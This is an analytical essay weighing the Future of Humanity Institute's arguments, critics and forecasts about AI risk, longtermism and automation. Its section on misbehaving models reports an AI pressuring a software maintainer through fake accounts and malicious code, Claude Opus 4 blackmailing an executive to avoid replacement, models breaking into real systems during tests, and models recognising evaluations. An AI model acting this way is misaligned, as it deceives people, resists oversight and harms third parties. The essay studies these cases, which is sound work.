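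Thorstad leaves out the possibility that matters most for FHI. Bostrom thought that a well-designed superintelligence might manage all the other risks and so end the dangerous period quite suddenly. Thorstad mentions this in a footnote and says that it raises too many questions for one paper. (He has argued elsewhere against an intelligence explosion.)

Assuming a constant risk also raises a more general problem, because the possibility that risk will fall can dominate the calculation even for someone who thinks it improbable. If there is just a 1% chance that risk drops after this century to one in 10,000 per century and stays there, that chance alone makes surviving this century worth about 100 centuries, compared with six if risk never changes. However, the argument then depends heavily on the third premise.

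The dispute affects how cost-effective reducing extinction risk looks beside other causes. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of FHI estimated the cost-effectiveness of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of extinction from biological threats by a relative 1%. One of their three models gave a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved, assuming that humanity would otherwise last a million years. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, added a 20% risk of extinction per century from all causes, which raised the cost to between $7,100 and $20,000. Good global health charities can save a year of life for about $100. However, the original figure hardly changes if the total risk is 1% per century, and even at 20%, the model with the highest estimate of biological risk gives $50 to $200.

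Thorstad's work seriously weakens the claim that tiny reductions in risk outweigh everything else. It does much less to weaken the case for working on a danger as large as AI, if Ord is right to put the risk at one in ten. About eight billion people are alive now, so removing one percentage point of extinction risk would save 80 million of them in expectation, without counting anyone's descendants. That case depends on whether Ord's estimate is roughly right and on how much it would cost to reduce the risk by a percentage point, which nobody knows.

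### Whether it is good to create people

Other philosophers reject the first premise. Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. This is the idea behind person-affecting views, which count only the interests of people who exist or will exist anyway. On such a view, extinction would still be terrible because it would kill everyone, but the 10²⁹ lives a second would not count. Kieran Setiya, a philosopher at MIT, argued in the *Boston Review* in 2022 that if this neutrality is right, the longtermists' calculations are based on a mistake, since extra lives do not by themselves make the world better.

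Setiya was reviewing *What We Owe the Future* by William MacAskill, another of effective altruism's founders. MacAskill answers with an argument that draws on the philosopher John Broome. Roughly, if adding a particular child leaves the world exactly as good as before, whether the child's life is decent or excellent, then the decent life and the excellent life are equally good, which is plainly false.

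A defender of neutrality can avoid the contradiction by saying that worlds with and without the child cannot be ranked. But then a policy that slightly harms people now and also creates some happy new ones might be neither better nor worse than doing nothing, although it seems worse. The longtermist view also has an awkward implication, because if extra worthwhile lives always add value, a vast population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller one that flourishes. Philosophers have disagreed about this since the 1980s, which is a reason not to let either view decide everything.

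### Torres and Gebru

Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, thinks longtermism is both mistaken and dangerous. In an October 2021 essay for *Aeon*, Torres argued that people who believe trillions of future lives are at stake can excuse neglecting or even harming people alive today. Torres's writing emphasizes Bostrom's remark that a disaster humanity recovered from could be "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Torres also feared that longtermists would neglect climate change because it is unlikely to kill everyone.

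Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* gives the fullest reply. Brennan points out that climate change mostly harms people who are not yet born, so anyone who accepts higher petrol prices to prevent it is already weighing future people against present ones. Longtermists worry more about AI because they think it likelier to kill everyone, and soon. Brennan concludes that the disagreement is about facts and that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it." This is fair as a comparison between AI and climate change, since Ord thinks AI is a hundred times likelier to cause an existential catastrophe. It is less convincing when the alternative is malaria nets, because the choice between funding nets and reducing either risk does depend on how much future people count. Brennan also says that Torres found little evidence of longtermists acting on their most alarming thought experiments, and Torres's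 published examples mostly support this.

In 2024 Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru published a broader attack in the journal *First Monday*. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, the paper traces the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. Gebru and Torres argue that the old prejudices survive in the new movements, and that companies use talk of safety and benefiting humanity to avoid answering for systems that harm marginalised people.

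Part of this history is well supported. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society soon afterwards. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. Globaia, a science-communication group that has published a digest of the paper, notes that his 2002 article on existential risks included "dysgenic pressures", the idea that humanity might become less intelligent because less intelligent people have more children. But Bostrom played down this risk, noting that measured IQ had been rising and that natural selection was too slow to matter before technology overtook it.

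The implications of this history are less clear. Twentieth-century eugenicists sterilised people by force, whereas transhumanists generally want adults to choose enhancements for themselves or their children. Gebru and Torres know this and call the later version a second wave of eugenics. Someone can also accept the argument about AI without being a transhumanist. As Brennan complains, Torres tends to treat everyone who holds one of the seven views as holding them all. And an argument can be sound whatever its origins. *Astronomical Waste* gives every life the same weight, and instrumental convergence has nothing to do with heredity.

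The paper makes one claim that does not depend on this ancestry. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can properly test AGI for safety because it has no defined purpose to test it against. Bostrom also doubted safety tests, because of the treacherous turn, but Gebru and Torres go further and ask whether anyone should build such a system at all.

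### The 1996 email

The charge of racism became more personal in January 2023. In 1996 Bostrom, then a 23-year-old student, had written to the Extropians' mailing list that black people were less intelligent than white people. He said he liked the bluntness of the claim, and used a racial slur to illustrate how he thought others would hear it. When he learned that somebody was searching the list's archives, he published the email himself with an apology. He called the email disgusting and said that it did not represent his views "then or now" and that he had apologised within a day of sending it. But he also wrote that he would leave it to people with more relevant knowledge to debate whether genes played any part in group differences. Many readers, including some effective altruists, thought this evasive.

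Oxford investigated, and in August 2023 Bostrom posted on his website that the university did not consider him a racist or think that he held racist views, and that it judged his apology sincere. That finding concerns his views and sincerity, and does not change the fact that the original email was racist.

Bostrom's email supports what Gebru and Torres say about the Extropian mailing list, where other members also ranked races by intelligence. It has no bearing on whether an AI could escape human control, because the argument that one could doesn't depend on his claim in the email or on his good character. But it does give people a reason to be wary when he asks them to rely on his judgment, for example about which futures would be good.

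### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other harms?

Gebru and many others who study AI's present effects also say that talk of extinction diverts attention from biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. *Nature* agreed in a June 2023 editorial. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper that disputes the editorial, quotes its advice to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

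Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested one version of the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. These political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three preregistered online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants from the United States and Britain. Some read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious each outcome would be.

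The headlines about extinction strengthened people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants in every group thought more likely than extinction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction did rate the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The third and larger experiment found no such drop.

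This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes ordinary people stop caring about bias or jobs. But the participants read five headlines once and answered straight away, so the experiments can't show what years of coverage might do. They also did not include the ministers, editors and foundations that critics mostly have in mind, whose time and money are limited. A minister who spends a morning on extinction can't spend it on welfare algorithms, but money that a longtermist foundation gives to AI safety would not necessarily have gone to research on bias.

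*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a different problem with FHI's message. In a test with 1,063 respondents, existential risk was the theme that mobilised people least in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children mobilised them most. If that holds more widely, campaigners who lead with extinction probably harm their own cause more than they harm other causes.

### Cremer and Kemp

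Carla Zoe Cremer, a former FHI researcher, and Luke Kemp, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, criticised their own field in "Democratising Risk", released in December 2021. They agree that human extinction is a real danger that deserves study, but object that the field approaches it through a "techno-utopian" mix of transhumanism, longtermism and the wish to maximise total welfare, an outlook that most of humanity does not share.

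Cremer and Kemp also object to the definition of existential risk, because it requires somebody to decide what humanity's potential is. Bostrom, for instance, counts permanent technological stagnation as an existential catastrophe. By that definition, a society that freely chose never to settle space or build thinking machines could have suffered an existential catastrophe even if its members were content. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study extinction separately from the pursuit of any particular utopia, and they want the public to have a say in which risks to run. They also worry that people who think everything is at stake will be drawn to drastic remedies, such as the worldwide surveillance Bostrom has discussed as a way to stop someone from using a devastating technology.

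How much danger to accept, and in exchange for what benefit, is a matter for a vote. One answer to the objection is that the chance of a virus killing everyone is not a matter for a vote, which is true. But the probabilities in this field are largely the judgments of a small and rather similar group of people, including Ord, so consulting a wider range of people might improve them too.

Cremer wrote that the two of them had lost friends and collaborators over the paper, and had argued with colleagues about whether funders would turn against them. That worry was reasonable in a field with few large donors, whether or not any of them would have withdrawn support. In 2023 she described a system the Centre for Effective Altruism had tested for scoring people's expected long-term value. Globaia quotes her as saying that points "could only be earned above an IQ of 120". This is better evidence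 than Huxley's career for Gebru and Torres's charge of a fixation on intelligence.

### Counting only the living

Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone with a person-affecting view, who cares only about existing people, has to value speed as well as safety if some people alive today might survive to enjoy a vastly better future. A good future that arrives after they die does nothing for them. Bostrom (2026) applies this reasoning to AI in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

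His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, everyone could have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everybody. Launching increases life expectancy if

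(1 − x) · 1400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. The answer depends heavily on the medicine. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom also considers the case where AI becomes safer over time, since a choice between launching now and never is unrealistic. About 2.5% of the people now alive would die during each year of waiting. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, his basic formula recommends waiting until the risk has fallen to about 19% and then launching. That takes about nine years from a starting risk of 50%, and about eight months from 20%. Waiting one more year at that point would remove nearly two percentage points of risk, which, by the reasoning of *Astronomical Waste*, is worth a delay of almost 20 million years.

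More elaborate versions of the model add discounting, risk aversion and safety tests. In these versions, the best strategy is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause before full deployment for some months or a few years, during which researchers can study the actual system. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The two papers are compatible because they count different people's interests. Bostrom leaves the analysis that includes future generations for later work and says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy. His result is awkward for critics who accused him of neglecting the living, because anyone who counts only the living and accepts his assumptions about medicine has a reason to take a much larger risk of extinction than longtermism would allow.

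Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who names Bostrom as one of the main influences on his views about AI, was appalled. In *Full speed ahead!*, he calls Bostrom's promise of future work "a kind of deniability clause" and holds him responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first. He also argues that the model misrepresents the people it is meant to serve. Many of them care about future generations, and he expects most would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. Above all, he objects that Bostrom does not mention consent. Häggström thinks developers should have the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

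Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. The analogy supports Häggström, because surgeons ask the patient before operating. A vote would not fully solve the problem, because the patients have different interests. About 170,000 people die every day, and on Bostrom's figures the old and the sick have reason to want an earlier launch than the young, who have more to lose if it goes wrong.

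## Which of FHI's predictions and priorities held up

Bostrom's 2026 calculations, like most of the earlier arguments, depend on guesses about what AI will be able to do and when. FHI made some forecasts and collected many more from AI researchers, and enough time has passed to judge several of them.

### Computing power and Go

Bostrom's first forecast is older than FHI. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998), written in 1997, he asked when computers would match the raw processing power of a human brain. He got an upper figure of about 10¹⁷ operations a second by multiplying the number of neurons by the connections per neuron and their signalling rate. A lower figure of 10¹⁴ came from the roboticist Hans Moravec's work on the retina. If computing power kept doubling every 12 to 18 months, the fastest supercomputer would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the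 upper one between 2015 and 2024.

This prediction was right. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed the lower figure in 2005, and the Summit supercomputer passed the higher one in 2018. Bostrom's *When Machines Outsmart Humans* had by then narrowed the upper date to "before 2019", which was also right, but only narrowly.

His predictions about software were less accurate. He offered "a wild guess" that by about 2012 neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough for engineers to copy them. He also thought that backpropagation, a standard way to train neural networks, worked poorly beyond a few thousand neurons. Engineers now use it to train the largest models, which they developed without copying the brain. In 2008, FHI published a roadmap for whole brain emulation, the simulation of a particular brain in software. Sandberg reports steady growth in that small field, but it has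 had little influence on the AI of 2026.

Bostrom was more careful about superintelligence itself. In 2008 he gave it less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014), he called human-level AI "very likely" if progress continued, but said its arrival was difficult to date. Neither statement has been proven wrong so far.

*Superintelligence* contains one short-range forecast. Bostrom noted that Go programs had been gaining about one rank a year and that at this rate they might beat the world champion in about a decade. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, in March 2016. It beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, in May 2017, as AI Impacts records. Bostrom's estimate was about seven years too late. He had extrapolated from older programs just before deep learning replaced them. Most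 AI researchers had also expected to wait close to a decade, according to the Future of Life Institute (2016).

### What the surveyed experts expected

FHI's surveys report their respondents' forecasts rather than the institute's own. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) questioned 549 people from four groups in 2012 and 2013, and 170 replied. They asked when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median estimates were a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. The median estimate of the chance that superintelligence would follow was 10% within two years and 75% within 30 years.

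Many respondents had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised. Coefficient Giving thinks that, of all the groups polled in such surveys up to then, only the hundred most-cited authors avoided the usual sampling problems. That group's median date for a 50% chance was 2050, a decade later than the whole sample's.

AI in 2026 can't yet do most human professions, particularly the physical ones. That does not refute a 10% chance by 2022, and it is too early to judge the 2040 date or the view of most of Etzioni's respondents that superintelligence was more than 25 years away. FHI's survey is more useful as a record of how unsure people were than as a forecast. When asked which research would contribute most, 48% of respondents chose cognitive science and 40% chose artificial neural networks, the approach that has since produced nearly all the progress.

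In mid-2016, FHI researchers and others ran a larger survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). The 352 respondents, 21% of those contacted, had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. Another group of respondents was asked about automating every occupation, which is logically much the same question, and the answer was 122 years. The gap suggests that many respondents did not have a settled view.

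Grace and colleagues also asked when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks, and several of these forecasts have clear outcomes. Respondents gave AI a 50% chance of doing each task by the date shown below.

| Task | Forecast | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | The program Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player poker in 2019 | About right |
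| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant | 2022 | A leading research robot managed 30 to 40 garments an hour in 2022 | Too early |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2026 | GPT-4 got the top grade in an American history exam that includes essays, in March 2023 | Three years too late |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2050 | DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, in November 2025; the best human got 90 | 24 years too late |
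| Routinely prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals, and choose which to prove | 2059 | OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 | Mostly met, 33 years early |

The survey question behind the mathematics forecast required machines to find their own theorems, and to do so routinely. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to show that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The proof would easily satisfy a top journal, but people had posed the problem long before. Routine success looks close, since Anthropic and OpenAI both released AI-written proofs of another famous conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, in November.

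The experts were slightly too optimistic about manual dexterity, and they expected abstract reasoning to take decades longer than it did. They expected automating the job of AI researcher to take even longer, between 80 and 124 years depending on where they had studied.

### Takeoff and the leading project

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that how many projects reach superintelligence depends largely on the speed of takeoff. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, a project a few months ahead would finish its takeoff before its nearest rival's began. It could then have what he called a decisive strategic advantage, enough power to dominate the world. If takeoff lasts decades, several projects would probably advance together. Bostrom thought a fast takeoff more likely than a slow one, so he leaned towards expecting a single winner.

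Some of the best objections came from inside FHI. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on its governance team, set out his doubts in a 2018 talk, *How Sure Are We About This AI Stuff?*, and in a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours. He said the classic arguments assume that one system will leap from unremarkable to overwhelming abilities. He thought it more likely that abilities would improve across many systems, so that people would see problems early and work on them. He also questioned how much the orthogonality thesis showed. Developers shape a system's abilities and goals in the same training process, so he saw little reason to expect a system to become highly capable first and then be given a goal almost at random. Garfinkel still considered the risk worth studying, but he complained that hardly anyone had examined the arguments as closely as their influence warranted.

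Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) described advanced AI as an industry of many services, each with a limited job, rather than a single agent. Drexler, who was also at FHI, expected developers to use these services to automate AI research task by task. Progress could then become very fast without any system rewriting itself or pursuing its own goals in the world.

Thorstad disputes the growth assumption in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. Ideas tend to get harder to find. For example, keeping chips improving at their historic pace took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. A process can go no faster than its slowest essential part, and in fields such as computer chess, steady improvement has usually needed exponentially more computing power. He therefore expects recalcitrance in Bostrom's equation to rise as the system improves.

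By December 2026 no project had pulled far ahead. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all close to the front, and the best Chinese models with downloadable weights were some months behind. The lead had also changed hands. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out, in a comment thread running since 2024 (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*), that OpenAI's rate of progress on a broad index of capabilities roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, after which Anthropic caught up with OpenAI.

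It is harder to judge whether progress is feeding on itself. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an article for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) looked at how well OpenAI's models predict unseen text at the end of their initial training. They found that the error fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times as fast. This could be the start of Bostrom's feedback loop, but gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives a more mundane explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research at once. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, adds that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and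 write code.

More direct evidence comes from Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company tested whether its model Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. In September, Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude had led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

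AI can do a large share of the work without speeding up research by much. Suppose AI does a fraction f of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace. Research then goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast, which is 1.35 times at 26%, twice at 50% and ten times at 90%. Anthropic's August risk report, as summarised in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), roughly fits this, since the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. The calculation supports Thorstad on bottlenecks, but it also shows how a steady rise in AI's share could produce a sudden acceleration as that share approaches 100%.

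Outsiders don't have enough evidence to settle the matter. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let evaluators see internal evidence but redacted most of what they found most informative, and much of that evidence could plausibly be read in several ways. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also found that the relevant abilities were getting harder to measure.

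So far Garfinkel and Drexler have been more accurate than Bostrom about how AI would develop, because progress has come through many systems and several firms. Drexler was less accurate about the kind of systems that would result. The leading ones are general-purpose models that act as agents, though developers often run them in large teams with limited tasks. Thorstad's case would be weaker if the acceleration of 2026 lasted. Bostrom's prediction of a fast takeoff has not yet been tested, because the takeoff would start from roughly human-level AI.

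### Human values and misbehaving models

Bostrom expected human values to be very difficult to specify. A programmer can't write down "happiness" in code, and a crude substitute could lead to disaster. For example, an AI told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into grins. Language models changed this problem because they learn what people mean from enormous amounts of text and usually interpret ordinary requests sensibly.

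In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch, argued that an important part of alignment had turned out easier than predicted. He was mainly criticizing Yudkowsky and his colleagues, who had thought it very hard to obtain a function that ranks outcomes about as well as a human would. Barnett argued that GPT-4 came close to being such a function, since anybody could describe an action to it and get a reasonable moral judgment. He did not claim that this solved alignment.

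Yudkowsky and others replied that they had always expected a capable AI to understand human values, and that the difficulty was making it act on them. Bostrom's book supports this reply, because he says that an AI might know its programmers meant something else and still pursue the goal they gave it. But Barnett has a good point about the order of events. Bostrom worried that developers would have to instil values before a system could understand them. Developers now have models that understand a great deal but are still fairly easy to correct, and they use these models' judgments to train others.

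Tests in 2026 showed the gap between understanding and acting. In a UK AI Security Institute test that July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although when asked separately it often said that attacking would be harmful. No harm resulted, and the institute had switched off the safeguards against cyberattacks. Still, the results fit the reply much better than the hope that understanding would be enough.

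The fake accounts also partly fit instrumental convergence. Nobody had given the model the goal of deceiving the maintainer, but it did so because that helped with the task. Anthropic called this "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) is a closer match. It put 16 models from several developers into simulated companies, where some learned that they were about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs. This is the kind of self-preservation Bostrom described, though the experimenters had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid being replaced.

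Four other incidents look more like recklessness. In each, a Claude model broke into real outside systems during a security test. It had been told that it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and continued with the task, and it found no attempt at concealment. An agent with a hidden plan would have had good reason to avoid such a conspicuous failure.

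None of this conduct amounts to the treacherous turn, but the institute's replays encountered the same underlying problem. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, so their lower attack rate alone isn't enough to tell whether they had become better behaved or better at recognising a test.

### Races between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), FHI's best-known formal work on competition, models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking precautions slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e,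 where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster with n teams is

1 − µ/(en),

or zero if µ is at least en. More teams and more hostility therefore raise the danger. It falls as µ grows, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

Surprisingly, the risk can rise when teams know more. For two completely hostile teams with µ set to 2, the formula gives no risk if they know nothing. If each knows its own capability, the risk is 33%, because a team that learns it is weak has to cut precautions to have a chance of winning. If everyone knows everything, the risk is 42%. The leading team then knows how close its rival is. It can be careful when the gap is large, but it drops most of its precautions when the gap is small, and on average the added risk from close races is greater.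 However, when capability matters little and enmity is low, publishing everyone's capabilities can be safer than having each team know only its own.

"Racing to the Precipice" presents a model rather than a forecast, so it has no dates to check. Its starting point, several rivals close together, describes 2026 better than the lone leader in *Superintelligence* does. Its assumption that the winner takes everything is less realistic, because in practice the lead has kept changing. Its result on information bears directly on a current proposal. OpenAI and Anthropic published their loss figures in late 2026, partly so that laboratories could agree when to slow down. In the model, such openness is dangerous if the teams keep competing. But Armstrong and colleagues recognised that secrecy makes trust harder to build, and that an agreement could end the race altogether.

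### Malicious use

FHI also worried about people using AI to do harm. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) forecast that over about the next five years, unless defenders kept up, AI would make existing attacks cheaper and more common, make new kinds possible, and make attacks better targeted and harder to trace. The paper's 26 authors came from FHI, Cambridge, OpenAI and elsewhere, so the forecast isn't FHI's alone.

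The clearest large-scale rise in cyberattacks came later. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency called the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and said good security practice would have stopped nearly all those it had seen. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Many of the breaches reported in October probably involved AI.

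Brundage and colleagues were right about the direction of change and the falling cost of attacks, though their forecast was somewhat early. So far, new kinds of attack have mattered less than the increase in familiar ones. They also urged researchers to consider restricting access to some dangerous work. That advice looks reasonable now that attackers rely partly on cheap open models, though defenders can use them too.

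### The 47% figure

*The Future of Employment* (2013) produced the most famous number connected with FHI, an estimate that 47% of American jobs were in occupations at high risk of automation. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who wrote the paper, worked in the neighbouring Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, which Bostrom directed. Sandberg justifiably calls the claim "misunderstood".

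Frey and Osborne asked machine-learning researchers to judge whether computers could do each of 70 occupations. They then used a statistical model to extend those judgments to 702 occupations, based on how much each required features such as dexterity, originality and persuasion. They were estimating which jobs could technically be automated at some unspecified point, "perhaps a decade or two" away, not whether employers would automate them or whether unemployment would rise. A 2016 study for the OECD looked at the tasks individual workers do, instead of treating each occupation as a whole, and estimated that 9% of American jobs could be automated.

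American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs since May 2023 that companies had blamed on AI, a little over 0.1% of jobs. Frey and Osborne's 47% was not a forecast of mass unemployment by now, and such a forecast would have been wrong.

Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations is easier to fault. They gave telemarketers a 99% chance of automation and software developers about 4%, because they thought originality would protect developers. AI now writes most of the code at leading laboratories. Developers still have other work to do, but Frey and Osborne made much the same mistake as the researchers in the 2016 survey, who expected machines to fold shirts long before proving theorems.
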